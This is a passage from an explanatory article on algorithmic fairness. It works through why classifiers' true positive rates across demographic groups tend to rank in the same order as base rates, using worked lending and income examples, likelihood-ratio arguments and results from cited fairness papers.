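For a task such as predicting income, it may be more natural to assume that risk, meaning the true probability of the positive label, depends on the features in the same way for everyone. Two people with the same education, occupation and working hours would then be equally likely to earn more than $50,000, whichever groups they belong to, so an optimal model would give them the same score even if it is group-aware. Base rates can still differ, because the groups may have different jobs and levels of education.

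This assumption and the previous one can't both hold when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. If positives had the same distribution of features in every group, and so did negatives, then by Bayes' rule the same features would imply a higher risk in the group with the higher base rate.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) explains error rates through a group's risk distribution, the spread of its members' true probabilities between 0 and 1. The mean of this distribution is the base rate, so groups with different base rates must have different risk distributions, whichever features the model uses. The distribution's shape depends on the features, because informative features push most people towards 0 or 1 and uninformative ones leave them near the mean.

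Here are two invented groups of 100 people, J and K, with three levels of risk:

| Risk | People in J | Positives in J | People in K | Positives in K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 59 | 100 | 41 |

A model that classifies everyone with a risk above 0.6 as positive finds 40 of J's 59 positives, a TPR of 0.68, and 16 of K's 41, a TPR of 0.39. With a threshold of 0.4, the TPRs are 0.93 in J and 0.76 in K. J has the higher TPR at both thresholds, even though people with the same risk get the same classification in both groups.

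This is because J's positives tend to be higher-risk than K's. About two-thirds of J's positives have a risk of 0.8, compared with about two-fifths of K's. A larger share of K's positives were unlikely to be positive given the available evidence, and any model limited to the same features would have difficulty identifying them.

### The likelihood-ratio condition

A group with a higher base rate does not always have a higher TPR. It is guaranteed to have one if the ratio of its members to the other group's members at the same level of risk never falls as risk rises. For example, J has 0.4 times as many members as K at a risk of 0.2, the same number at 0.5 and 2.5 times as many at 0.8. Statisticians call this condition the monotone likelihood ratio property, or say that the likelihood ratio orders the two distributions.

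The proof has two parts. The first is that the property carries over from the whole group to its positives. If *f*(*p*) is the density of a group's risk distribution, the density among its positives is *p* · *f*(*p*)/*b*, since people enter that set in proportion to their risk. Dividing J's density by K's gives

(*f*<sub>J</sub>(*p*) / *f*<sub>K</sub>(*p*)) × (*b*<sub>K</sub> / *b*<sub>J</sub>)

The factor *p* cancels, leaving the original ratio times a constant, so if the original ratio rises with risk, this one does too. In the table, the ratios of positives are 4/10, 15/15 and 40/16, which are again 0.4, 1 and 2.5.

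Second, a rising ratio puts a larger share of J's positives than of K's above any threshold. Both densities add up to 1, so neither can be larger everywhere, and a rising ratio must start below 1 and end above 1. J's density is therefore smaller than K's at risks below a single crossing point and larger at risks above it. If the threshold is above the crossing, a larger share of J's positives lies above the threshold, and if it is below the crossing, a smaller share of J's positives lies below the threshold, which again leaves a larger share above. J's TPR is thus at least as high as K's at every threshold. The same argument applied to the whole groups shows that J also has the higher base rate. If the property holds for every pair of groups, the rankings by base rate and by TPR match at any common threshold, apart from ties.

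*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) uses this condition to detect when decision-makers apply different thresholds to different groups. One of its lemmas generalizes the argument above. It states that two distributions meet the condition exactly when their order stays the same under every positive reweighting. Weighting people by their risk is the case that gives the TPR. Camp's proof that certain groups must have unequal TPRs also relies on likelihood ratios.

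Many common families of distributions have the property. Gaebler and Goel's list includes normal distributions with equal variances and distributions whose logits are normal with equal variances. In the example with groups P, Q, R and S, the logits of the positives' scores are normal with a variance of 4 in every group, and only their means differ. The likelihood-ratio condition therefore covers that example too, even though the example started from the opposite assumption about features.

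The condition is connected to *D* in beta distributions, which researchers often use to model probabilities. A beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). If two groups have the same α + β, they have the same *D*, 1/(α + β + 1), and their likelihood ratio order matches the order of their base rates. So when beta-distributed groups have equal separation, their true positive rates follow the same order as their base rates, with or without a threshold.

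Gaebler and Goel checked the condition in data on online loan applications, law graduates' bar exam results, COMPAS scores and police stops. In each dataset, they estimated people's risk and compared white people with Black people and with Hispanic people. The condition held only approximately in every comparison. They expect it to fail when risk is much easier to predict for one group than for another, because the risk distribution is then more spread out for the group that is easier to predict.

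This is reasonable evidence that matching orders should be common, but it has two limitations. First, the risks were estimates, sometimes from incomplete data. For example, a lender sees repayment only from people who received loans. Second, Gaebler and Goel compared pairs of racial groups. A perfect match across eight intersectional subgroups would need all 28 pairs to be in the right order, and small subgroups are more likely to have unusual risk distributions.

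### Infra-marginality

Economists and statisticians had already encountered this phenomenon, which they called infra-marginality, when trying to detect discrimination by police and lenders. The margin is the decision threshold. If an officer searches every driver who seems at least 10% likely to be carrying contraband, drivers at 10% are at the margin, and the officer applies the same standard to them regardless of group. But statistics such as the TPR also depend on people far from the margin, whose numbers vary between groups.

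*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) credits Ian Ayres with the first detailed discussion of the problem, in 2002, and gives a simple example in which white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers apply the same threshold to both groups, searching anyone whose chance exceeds 10%. Searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50%. An analyst who looked only at these success rates might conclude that officers searched Black drivers on weaker evidence.

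Simoiu and colleagues were interested in the success rate, which corresponds to the PPV, but their example also produces a gap in TPRs. Suppose 10% of the drivers in each group are high-risk. The base rates are then 8.4% for white drivers and 5.9% for Black drivers. Officers search 89% of the white drivers carrying contraband and 85% of the Black drivers carrying it. The group with the higher base rate also has the higher TPR, and the only cause is the difference in risk between the two groups' high-risk drivers, who are all well above the threshold.

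Adding people to a dataset can change a group's base rate and TPR without changing any decision about the people already in it. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors begin to enforce low-level drug laws mainly against Black people, and that the people newly arrested have a low risk of violent reoffending. Adding them to the data lowers the group's FPR. TPRs can fall in a similar way. If 50 people with a risk of 0.2 join the 100 people in group J, the group's base rate drops from 0.59 to 0.46 and its TPR at the 0.6 threshold drops from 0.68 to 0.58, although the model classifies the original 100 as before.

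Corbett-Davies and Goel also used data on real defendants in Broward County, Florida, to train a model that predicts rearrest for violent offences. Police rearrested 21% of Black defendants for such offences, compared with 12% of white defendants. The model's AUC was almost the same in both groups, at 0.76 and 0.75, but the risk distributions differed considerably and the FPR was much higher for Black defendants. The four invented groups of borrowers likewise had different error rates despite similar predictive power.

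Some later work uses "infra-marginality" differently. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) defines a classifier's infra-marginality as how often its decisions differ from those of a single threshold on true risk. A classifier that applies such a threshold perfectly has no infra-marginality by this definition, but it can still have the gaps in error rates that Simoiu and colleagues described.

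### Why better training does not remove the gap

Better training or more data would not necessarily close these gaps. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a calibrated score cannot have both equal soft TPRs and equal soft FPRs across groups unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Liu and colleagues then calculated a minimum size for the gap that applies to any score, including one from a near-optimal model.

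They measured what they call the separation gap. For each group and each label, take the distance between the group's average score and the average for everyone with that label. Then average these distances over the population. For the positive label this compares soft TPRs, and for the negative label it compares soft FPRs. The bound is

separation gap ≥ *C* · *Q* − 2√((*L* − *L**)/κ)

*Q* is the average distance between a group's base rate and the overall base rate, weighted by group size. It is zero if all base rates are equal. For four groups of equal size with base rates of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the overall rate is 0.35 and *Q* is 0.10.

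*C* is the share of the label's variance that the features and the group don't explain, so it measures how noisy the task is. If perfect prediction is possible, *C* is zero and the bound allows a gap of zero. If *D* is 0.3 in each of the four groups, *C* is about 0.66.

The last term measures how far the model is from optimal. *L* is the model's average loss, and *L** is the loss of the best possible score, which uses both the features and the group. The constant κ depends on the loss function and equals 1 for squared error. As the model improves, *L* approaches *L**, the term shrinks to zero, and the guaranteed minimum rises to *C* · *Q*. In the four-group example, *C* · *Q* is 0.066, and calculating the optimal score's separation gap directly gives exactly the same number.

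The bound weakens quickly for models that are not quite optimal. In this example the lowest possible squared error is about 0.15, and if a model's error were only 0.0011 higher, the guaranteed minimum gap would be zero. The model could still have a gap, but the theorem would no longer guarantee one. So the theorem does not show that reducing the gap must make a model much less accurate.

The experiments are more informative about ordinary models. Liu and colleagues trained logistic regressions on increasing amounts of data about the 48,842 people in the Adult dataset and 7,214 defendants in Broward County. With more data from Adult, the loss fell and the scores came closer to meaning the same thing in every group, but the separation gap did not shrink. For race in the Broward data, the gap settled at about 0.05. More data of the same kind will therefore not remove the gap, but new features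 could if they made the outcome easier to predict, because that would reduce *C*.

The theorem constrains the size of the gap, but it uses absolute distances, so it does not determine which group has the higher scores. It also combines soft TPRs with soft FPRs, and the whole gap can come from the soft FPRs. For example, a group with a base rate of 0.5 and a *D* of 0.3 has the same soft TPR, 0.65, as a group with a base rate of 0.4 and a *D* of about 0.42. Their soft FPRs are 0.35 and 0.23, and that difference alone is enough to satisfy the bound.

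## When do the two rankings come apart?

A group with a lower base rate can have a higher TPR if its outcomes are easier to predict. Suppose that a model knows everyone's true risk and classifies people with a risk above 0.5 as positive. Groups G and H have 100 members each:

| Group | Risk | People | Positives | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.6 | 50 | 30 | positive |
| G | 0.4 | 50 | 20 | negative |
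| H | 0.6 | 50 | 30 | positive |
| H | 0 | 50 | 0 | negative |

The base rate is 0.5 in G and 0.3 in H. The model finds 30 of G's 50 positives (a TPR of 0.6) and all 30 of H's (a TPR of 1), so G has the higher base rate but the lower TPR. The order is also reversed without a threshold, since the soft TPRs are 0.52 for G and 0.60 for H.

The model treats people with a risk of 0.6 identically in both groups, so the difference in true positive rates comes from the other half of each group. In G, these people are nearly as likely to be positive, and the model misses 20 positives among them, while H's other half contains no positives. H's risks are more spread out than G's, so its positives are easier to identify. The likelihood-ratio condition fails here because the ratio of G's members to H's first rises with risk and then falls.

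The simulation by Darapaneni and colleagues had the same two base rates, but the group with the higher base rate had the higher TPR because the signal was equally informative in both groups. Base rates alone therefore do not determine which group has the higher TPR. Simoiu and colleagues made a similar point about police searches, where officers can more easily tell innocent from guilty drivers in a group whose risks vary more.

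### How much easier prediction has to be

For calibrated scores, the formula for the soft TPR can be rearranged as

1 − soft TPR = (1 − *b*)(1 − *D*)

The first factor is the share of the group with the negative label, and the second is the share of the label's variance that the score does not explain. In the example, the product is 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48 for G and 0.7 × 0.57 = 0.40 for H. H has a larger share of negatives, but its soft TPR is still higher because its outcomes are much more predictable.

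Real base rates give a sense of how much predictability must differ for the two rankings to disagree. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses Californian census data from 2013 to 2018, in which 50% of white workers, 45% of Asian workers and 20% of Hispanic workers earned more than $50,000. If *D* were 0.3 for white workers, Asian workers would need a *D* above 0.37 to have a higher soft TPR, and Hispanic workers would need one above 0.57. A small difference in predictability can therefore reverse the order of neighbouring groups, but reversing the order of the top and bottom groups requires a large one.

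### Four ways in which groups can differ

Pfohl and colleagues asked when a good model should be expected to perform equally well for every group. Their answer depends on how the data arise. Sometimes the features help cause the outcome, as education and working hours help determine income. Sometimes the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. They describe two basic ways for groups to differ in each situation:

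| Case | Same in every group | Different between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | risk for people with the same features | mix of features |
| Outcome shift | mix of features | risk for people with the same features |
| Label shift | mix of features among people with the same label | base rate |
| Presentation shift | base rate | mix of features among people with the same label |

Real data can combine these cases. In their diagrams, Pfohl and colleagues attribute the differences to unobserved factors that vary between groups, and they do not treat group membership itself as a cause of anything.

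The earlier derivations for thresholded TPRs rely on two assumptions, covariate shift and label shift. Under covariate shift, TPRs often follow base rates, but G and H could belong to such a population and have TPRs in the opposite order to their base rates. Under presentation shift, base rates are equal, but TPRs can still differ because one group's positives are harder to recognise.

Under outcome shift, the group with the higher base rate can have the lower TPR. Suppose that half of each of two groups, M and N, have strong features and half have weak ones. The risks for people with strong and weak features are 0.8 and 0.4 in M, and 0.6 and 0.2 in N, so the base rates are 0.6 in M and 0.4 in N. A group-blind model that classifies only people with strong features as positive finds 40 of every 60 positives in M, a TPR of 0.67, and 30 of every 40 in N, a TPR of 0.75. The model misses a larger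 share of M's positives because M's additional positives are split evenly between people with strong and weak features, which raises the share with weak features.

If the groups are equally large, an optimal group-blind model also gives M a lower soft TPR than N (0.57 compared with 0.60). A group-aware model with a threshold of 0.5 would classify the same people as positive, but its soft TPRs would be 0.67 in M and 0.50 in N. The groups' soft TPRs would then rank in the same order as their base rates, but their ordinary TPRs would not. Wang and colleagues measured only soft TPRs, so their results don't show what would happen once someone chose a threshold.

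### Label shift and group-blind models

Label shift is the only one of the four cases that guarantees equal TPRs. Pfohl and colleagues show that under label shift, a group-blind model has the same TPR in every group, however much the base rates differ. The model's score depends only on the features, and positives have the same mix of features in every group, so they also have the same mix of scores. The TPRs are therefore equal at any threshold, even if the model is bad.

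This guarantee doesn't hold for a group-aware model, because it can use each group's base rate. The earlier lending example with groups P, Q, R and S was a case of label shift, and the optimal group-aware model's TPR fell from 0.84 in P to 0.62 in S. If the four groups are equally large, an optimal group-blind model applies the overall base rate of 0.35 to everyone. Its TPR is 0.76 and its FPR is 0.10 in all four groups.

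In this example, ignoring group membership raises the share of wrong predictions only slightly, from 14.1% to 14.8%, but it changes who gets loans. More repayers in S and fewer in P get loans, and the FPR in S doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. The scores are also no longer calibrated within groups, since borrowers in P repay more often than borrowers in S with the same score.

Because the baseline in the 2022 study was group-aware, some of its rank agreement may have come from the demographic attributes among its inputs.

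*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader condition for equal TPRs. A neural network converts the features into an internal representation and calculates the score from it. If the representations of positives have the same distribution in every group, the TPRs are equal even if the original features differ.

### When other features reveal the group

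Removing the group attribute may achieve little if the remaining features reveal it. Imagine that the lender has equal numbers of applicants from P and S and stops recording their group, but uses a postcode that indicates the right group for 90% of them. The model can learn that base rates differ between postcodes and ask for a better credit history in postcodes where most people belong to S. (The example assumes that postcode has no other connection to repayment.)

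| What the lender's model uses | TPR in P | TPR in S |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history only | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Credit history and postcode | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Credit history and group | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The postcode restores 14 of the gap's 22 points. The lender's data no longer satisfy label shift, because repayers in P and S now differ in a feature that the model uses.

Pfohl and colleagues explain that an optimal group-blind score is an average of the scores a group-aware model would give the person as a member of each group, weighted by each group's probability given the features. If the features identify the group almost with certainty, one weight is close to 1 and the two models give nearly the same score. This is true in all four causal cases.

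The other features predict group membership better in some datasets than in others. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained models to make this prediction. The AUC was 0.93 for sex and 0.99 for marital status in the Adult dataset, but only 0.69 for race in COMPAS. Dropping sex from a model trained on Adult would therefore remove much less information about group membership than dropping race from one trained on COMPAS.

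### Which case fits the census tasks?

Pfohl and colleagues also studied two of the census tasks from the 2022 paper, income (about 950,000 people) and public health coverage (about 730,000). They divided people into six racial and ethnic groups and trained gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, with and without group membership as an input. If people with the same features had the same risk in every group, as under covariate shift, adding group membership should not improve predictions.

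For income, group membership improved predictions only slightly, and differences in the groups' features accounted for more of the differences in performance, according to an evaluation that reweighted the population. This suggests that the income task is closer to covariate shift. For public coverage, group membership improved predictions for nearly every group. Without it, people with the same score had different chances of being insured depending on their group, and this was true for nearly every group, so covariate shift describes this task poorly.

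The causal structure behind these data is unknown, and these results only narrow down the possibilities. They suggest that subgroup TPRs would fall in much the same order under a group-blind income model as under a group-aware one, because the two models' scores would be similar. The choice between the two could matter more for public coverage. The tests used only race and ethnicity, so the results could differ for subgroups defined by marital status or disability.

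### Groups that a model predicts less well

A model can also have a low TPR for a group because it has learned the group's patterns badly. If the groups with low base rates are also small, this could explain the rank agreement instead. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence from tests on Black women, the smallest of their four race-sex subgroups. They trained the baseline on one subgroup at a time, with the same number of examples each time, and tested it on Black women. The table gives the AUC as a percentage, with 95% confidence intervals.

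| Task | Trained on Black women | Trained on white women | Trained on Black men | Trained on white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 ± 2 | 77 ± 2 | 75 ± 1 | 76 ± 1 |
| Public coverage | 74 ± 1 | 71 ± 1 | 73 ± 2 | 72 ± 2 |
| Travel time | 67 ± 2 | 63 ± 2 | 64 ± 2 | 59 ± 1 |

For income, the choice of training group hardly changed the AUC, so a shortage of Black women in the training data is unlikely to make a model worse at ranking them. For travel time, the AUC was 67 after training on Black women but 59 after training on white men, so a shortage could make the ranking substantially worse.

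The researchers then looked for the mixture of examples from white women and Black men that gave the best predictions for Black women, and replaced some of those examples with examples from Black women. This helped little for public coverage but raised the AUC for travel time, although the results were noisy.

These experiments measured AUC, so they cannot rule out an effect of group size on the TPR. Having few training examples can raise or lower a group's TPR. If the model learns the group's patterns badly, it may give the group's positives lower scores. But if it fails to learn that the group's base rate is low, it may score those positives closer to the overall average, which raises the group's TPR. The group-blind lender scored S closer to the average in this way, and S's TPR rose from 0.62 to 0.76.

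Small groups also make the measured ranking less reliable. With 50 positives and a true TPR of 0.7, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so two groups could easily swap ranks between test sets.

### Separating group size from base rate

Larger groups do not always have higher base rates. In Pfohl and colleagues' income data, white people are the largest group and have the highest base rate, but Hispanic people are the second-largest group and have the lowest. Kendall's tau between group size and base rate is 0.33 for income and −0.20 for public coverage. If size were the main influence on TPRs, we would not expect TPRs to follow base rates equally well in both tasks.

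Ceccon and colleagues varied the disadvantaged group's size and its recorded base rate separately. In one experiment they removed some or all of the group's members from the training data. In another they kept everyone but relabeled some of the group's positives as negative, which lowers the recorded base rate. They left the test data unchanged and did not use the group attribute as an input. The table shows the advantaged group's TPR minus the disadvantaged group's, averaged over ten runs.

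| Outcome and groups | Base rates | Original data | Disadvantaged group removed | 20% of its positives relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income: men, women | 0.31, 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| High income: married, unmarried | 0.45, 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| No reoffence: white, Black | 0.61, 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Low crime rate: white, other | 0.73, 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
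| Employment: white, other | 0.57, 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Good credit: over 25, 25 or under | 0.73, 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Chest disease: men, women | 0.41, 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Skin condition: light skin, dark skin | 0.28, 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Removing the disadvantaged group from the training data changed the gap by a statistically significant amount in only three of the eight comparisons. The gap grew for women in the income and chest disease data, but shrank for unmarried people. In the other five comparisons it stayed about the same, although the crime and credit results varied a lot between runs. A lack of training examples therefore explains little of the gap in most of these datasets.

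Relabelling 20% of the positives had a significant effect in four comparisons, and relabelling all of them had a significant effect in six. In the income data, the 20% change lowered women's recorded base rate only from 11.4% to 9.1%, but the TPR gap grew from 8 to 21 percentage points. The COMPAS and employment data, where the other features reveal the group least, showed no significant effect even when Ceccon and colleagues relabelled every positive. This fits the postcode example, in which a group-blind model needs features that reveal the group to learn its base rate. However, relabelling also introduces errors into the labels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of base rates.

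Other recent work supports the conclusion that group size has no uniform effect. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, varied a group's share of the training data from 0 to 100% while keeping the total constant. Accuracy for some groups did not change. For images from one source in a skin lesion dataset, it was almost 10% lower when the model had not trained on any of them. How distinct the groups were in the model's internal representations predicted the effect better than a group's original share of the data or the imbalance between its positives and negatives, neither of which was a consistent predictor. In a compatible theoretical result, *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that two groups sharing one predictor can have the same expected loss from limited data, even if their sizes differ, provided their features have the same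 covariances.

The converse test is to make base rates equal and see whether the gap disappears. Parikh and colleagues did this by selecting subsets of several datasets and training group-blind models on them. In COMPAS, the gap in equalized odds, which covers both TPRs and FPRs, was 0.14 with equal base rates and 0.15 when they instead widened the difference in base rates by removing half the positives from the group with the lower rate. Most of the COMPAS gap therefore seems to come from something other than the difference in base rates. One candidate is presentation shift, because a classifier could partly distinguish the racial groups among people with the same label (AUC 0.65).

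## Why does the order survive fairness constraints?

A constraint on the max TPR difference limits how far apart the groups' TPRs can be, but doesn't determine which group has the highest. A lender trying to maximize accuracy under this constraint will change the TPRs only as much as necessary. The changes that lose the least accuracy bring the groups' TPRs closer together without changing their order.

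### The interval argument

If the max TPR difference may not exceed 0.05, all the TPRs must fit in an interval 0.05 wide. In the earlier lending example, the most accurate model gave P, Q, R and S TPRs of 0.84, 0.79, 0.72 and 0.62, which span 0.22. Suppose the lender can set a separate threshold for each group.

Lowering a group's threshold raises both its TPR and its FPR. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR, with FPR on the horizontal axis. If the curve is concave, each further gain in TPR adds more false positives than the last. The group's share of wrong predictions is then a U-shaped function of its TPR, with its minimum at the group's TPR before the constraint. An optimal score always has a concave curve, because lowering the threshold adds people who are less and less likely to be positive. For other scores, the lender can make the curve concave by choosing at random between two thresholds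 where needed.

If every group's TPR must lie between 0.71 and 0.76, the lender leaves R at 0.72. P and Q start above the interval, and since errors increase with distance from the bottom of the U, the permitted TPR with the fewest errors is 0.76 for both. S starts below the interval and moves up to 0.71. The new TPRs for P, Q, R and S are 0.76, 0.76, 0.72 and 0.71. P and Q are now tied, but no pair has reversed order. Wherever the interval lies, a group that started with a higher TPR than another ends with one at least as high.

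The best position for the interval depends on the sizes of the groups. The interval from 0.71 to 0.76 is the best one if S has about 2.3 times as many members as P and as Q. If all four groups are equally large, it lies slightly higher. These are the most accurate solutions for equal groups:

| Largest gap allowed | P | Q | R | S | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 14.1% |
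| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 14.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 14.4% |
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 14.8% |

With a limit of 0.10, the gap is less than half its original size, but Kendall's tau between base rates and TPRs is still 1. With a limit of 0.05, two of the six subgroup pairs are tied and tau is 0.67. In real data, sampling noise would break those ties at random, so a tight constraint can weaken the measured agreement without reversing the order of any pair. This would fit the 2022 study, where the order was least consistent under the algorithms with the smallest gaps.

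Reversing the order would also satisfy the constraint. If P and Q had TPRs of 0.73 and R and S had TPRs of 0.78, the gap would still be 0.05, but 15.2% of predictions would be wrong instead of 14.4%. The original order survives only because it is more accurate.

The same reasoning about intervals applies to the soft TPR, which Wang and colleagues measured. A soft TPR is an average of scores, and the usual training losses are convex functions of the scores, so a group's lowest possible loss is also a U-shaped function of its soft TPR.

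### Optimal thresholds for two groups

Statisticians have worked out the most accurate classifier under a fairness constraint in detail for two groups. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derived it from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing the most powerful statistical test with a limited rate of false alarms. They assumed that the true probabilities are known. For equal opportunity, the solution applies one threshold to each group:

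threshold for the group with the higher TPR = *q* / (2*q* − *t*)

threshold for the group with the lower TPR = *q* / (2*q* + *t*)

In each formula, *q* is the share of the whole population that belongs to that group and has the positive label. The number *t* is the same in both formulas and measures the strength of the correction. At *t* = 0, both thresholds are 0.5, the most accurate choice without a constraint.

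If the original gap is within the tolerance, *t* stays at 0. Otherwise the optimal *t* is the smallest one that brings the gap down to the tolerance. Zeng and colleagues proved that the gap never grows as *t* increases, so at the optimal *t* the group that began with the higher TPR is still ahead by exactly the tolerance. With two groups, the theory therefore leads to the same conclusion as the interval argument.

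The table applies these formulas to P and S alone, with a tolerance of 0.05.

| | Threshold in P | Threshold in S | TPR in P | TPR in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Groups equally large | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| S four times as large as P | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

When the groups are equally large, the threshold moves further in S than in P, because S has fewer positives and errors there add less to the total. If S is four times as large as P, its threshold moves less and P's moves more. P remains 5 points ahead in both cases. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) explains a similar rule for demographic parity, where the size of each group's shift depends on its number of members instead of its number of positives.

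Recent work builds on this result. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) uses a threshold solution of this kind to estimate the best possible trade-off between fairness and accuracy. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) chooses *t* by the same rule, as the smallest sufficient correction, so methods of this kind should also preserve the order of two groups.

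With more than two groups, the theory of Zeng and colleagues covers only exact demographic parity. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) formulates the approximate problem for any number of groups as a linear program, a type of optimisation that standard software can solve, with groups weighted by size. However, its constraint is equalized odds, so every pair of groups must be within the tolerance on both TPR and FPR. A group's TPR may have to change, even if it is already acceptable, because the group's FPR is not, so the interval argument no longer guarantees the order of the TPRs.

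Cruz and Hardt's experiments suggest that group-specific thresholds are a realistic benchmark for census data. They trained 1,000 models on each of the five prediction tasks that Wang and colleagues used, with data from the whole United States and four racial groups. Some were ordinary models, and others used various fairness algorithms, including one of the same type as RDC. Cruz and Hardt then took the most accurate model for each task and adjusted only its thresholds. At every level of unfairness, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error. They compared accuracy and the largest gap between groups but not the order of the groups, so the experiments support the assumption behind the interval argument but don't test its conclusion.

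### Why real algorithms can change the order

Many fairness algorithms don't adjust thresholds directly, and some can overshoot. Zeng and colleagues proved that resampling the training data can have the same effect as moving the thresholds. To imitate a threshold of *H* in a group, a developer multiplies the weight of the group's positives by 1 − *H* and the weight of its negatives by *H*, then trains as usual and applies a threshold of 0.5.

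If P and S are equally large, equal TPRs require thresholds of 0.65 in P and 0.32 in S. To get these thresholds, negatives in P should count 1.9 times as much as positives, and positives in S should count 2.2 times as much as negatives. If the developer used ratios of 3 and 2.7 instead, the TPRs would be 0.67 in P and 0.79 in S. The gap would reverse and be about half its original size. Wang and colleagues warn that fairness measures based on absolute differences hide such over-correction. Over-correction in some runs could also explain why RWT, a reweighting algorithm, produced a less consistent order than most of the other algorithms, although near-ties would have a similar effect.

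Other algorithms focus on whichever group is currently worst off, as GRY does when its auditor selects the subgroup with the largest violation. This doesn't affect the order at the exact optimum, but training moves in steps, and a step that helps the lowest group may carry it past the next one. For example, if the two lowest groups have TPRs of 0.70 and 0.71, one correction could raise the first to 0.73, and the algorithm would then correct the second. The final order of these two groups therefore depends on when training stops, while groups further apart are likely to keep their places.

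Constraints weighted by group size, by contrast, restrict small groups less than large ones. If a criterion multiplies each group's distance from the overall TPR by its share of all positives and caps the result at 0.01, a group with 40% of the positives can be at most 0.025 from the overall TPR. A group with 2% can be up to 0.5 away, so the criterion hardly restricts it. A small group with the lowest TPR can therefore stay at the bottom with its original gap. GRP and GRY both weight by size, and both kept the same subgroups at the top and bottom in the 2022 study's income task. But size weighting can also reverse the order of two groups if the constraint lowers a large group's TPR and leaves the TPR of a small group ranked slightly below it unchanged.

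Gaps can also return on new data. A flexible model may fit its training data so closely that it correctly classifies nearly every positive in every group. The TPRs are then all close to 1, so a penalty on the gap has almost nothing to correct. For people outside the training data, the scores again depend on base rates, and the original order can return. In a related experiment with finer Asian and Pacific Islander groups, Wang and colleagues found that training with the most detailed labels did not always give the smallest gap, and they suggest overfitting to small groups as one explanation. They expect methods that adjust predictions after training to overfit less, because such methods learn only one or two numbers per group.

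Finally, the lender may be barred from using group membership when making predictions. Zeng and colleagues show that the best classifier then adjusts each person's threshold according to their features. In their two-group setting, people whose features are typical of positives in the group with the higher TPR face a higher threshold. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) extends the theory to combinations of attributes, where the threshold depends on a weighted sum of the person's probabilities of belonging to each group. With two groups, the smallest sufficient correction still preserves the order. With several, the lender cannot change one group's TPR without affecting other groups with similar features, so two groups could swap places in the order.

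### When the true positive rates are exactly equal

Group-specific thresholds can also eliminate the TPR gap. All pairs are then tied on the data used to set the thresholds, apart from small rounding differences. On new data, sampling noise would determine the order, so tau would be about 0 on average.

Other rankings can still match the base rates perfectly, as the formulas for selection rate and PPV imply. Suppose a model has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in each of two groups:

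| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.80 | 0.50 |

For two groups with the same TPR and the same FPR, the selection-rate formula gives

difference in selection rates = difference in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

The better the model separates positives from negatives, the larger the last factor and the wider the gap in selection rates. A perfect model reproduces the difference in base rates in full. The selection rates are equal only if the base rates are equal or the model is no better than chance. Bargh and colleagues illustrate the second case with a classifier that, in both age groups, preselects 30% of the applicants who would repay a mortgage and 30% of those who would not. It satisfies both equalized odds and demographic parity, as would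 choosing 30% of applicants at random.

The thresholds can also follow the base rates. In the example with four equally large groups, to equalize TPRs, the lender must require a 65% chance of repayment from borrowers in P, 55% in Q, 44% in R and 32% in S. These thresholds all correspond to the same credit history, because equal opportunity makes the optimal group-aware model choose the same people as the group-blind model did. Tau between base rates and TPRs has dropped to 0, but tau between base rates and thresholds is 1. A high rank is a disadvantage here, because borrowers in higher-ranked groups face a stricter standard than equally risky borrowers in lower-ranked groups.

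### What equalising costs

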